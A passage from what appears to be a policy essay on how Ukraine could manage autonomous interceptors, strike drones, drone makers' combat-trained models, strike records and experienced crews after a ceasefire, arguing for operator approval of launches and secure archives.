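The settings on automated interceptors need to change first. Airlines will want to return soon after the shooting stops, and Ukraine would then face the same risk as the Gulf state in the export example. At the same error rate, 300 flights a day within reach of armed batteries would mean a mistake about every three days. Before the first passenger flight, every battery near an air route should require an operator's approval for each launch, and crews should have practised working that way. The air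 force would still need a mode for mass attacks in case the ceasefire failed.

Strike drones near the front pose a different risk, because a single unauthorised attack could restart the war. Commanders would need to switch off any function that searches for targets and store warheads separately from the drones. They would also need an exact count of what each brigade holds. Central purchasing records won't be enough, because units can also buy drones directly from makers and receive them from volunteers. Brigades could begin the count while they still have a reason to report accurately, for example if they must submit it to receive their next delivery.

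Many of the more than 500 drone makers would lose most of their orders at about the same time as the export fast track expired. Some would move abroad, merge or go bankrupt. A bankrupt firm's most valuable asset may be a model trained on Ukrainian combat footage, which its creditors would want to sell to the highest bidder. Purchase contracts signed now could require the ministry's consent to any transfer of such a model and give the state a copy if the firm closes. The ministry can insist on these terms while it is the main customer, but it will have much less influence over a company once it stops buying. Parliament also needs to have a permanent export law ready before the fast track expires. It usually extends martial law by 90 days at a time, so it could have less than three months' notice.

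Data raises the opposite problem, because officials may delete too much. Brigades will disband, pilots' tablets will be wiped for new users, and firms will clear servers that are expensive to run. Those devices may hold the only record of what a drone attacked after its link to the pilot failed. An order to preserve strike footage and launch records should take effect before units begin to disband, and an office that neither bought nor flew the weapons should keep the archive.

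The crews know things that no server recorded, such as which module tended to swerve towards the wrong vehicle. Once they go home, the ministry will struggle to find them. It could interview every departing pilot and analyst about suspected faults and promise not to punish anyone for failing to report one earlier, though that promise couldn't cover war crimes. The best pilots and target analysts could join a paid reserve that trains a few weeks a year, since an army that keeps its software but loses its experienced reviewers would have to rely more on the software in the next war.
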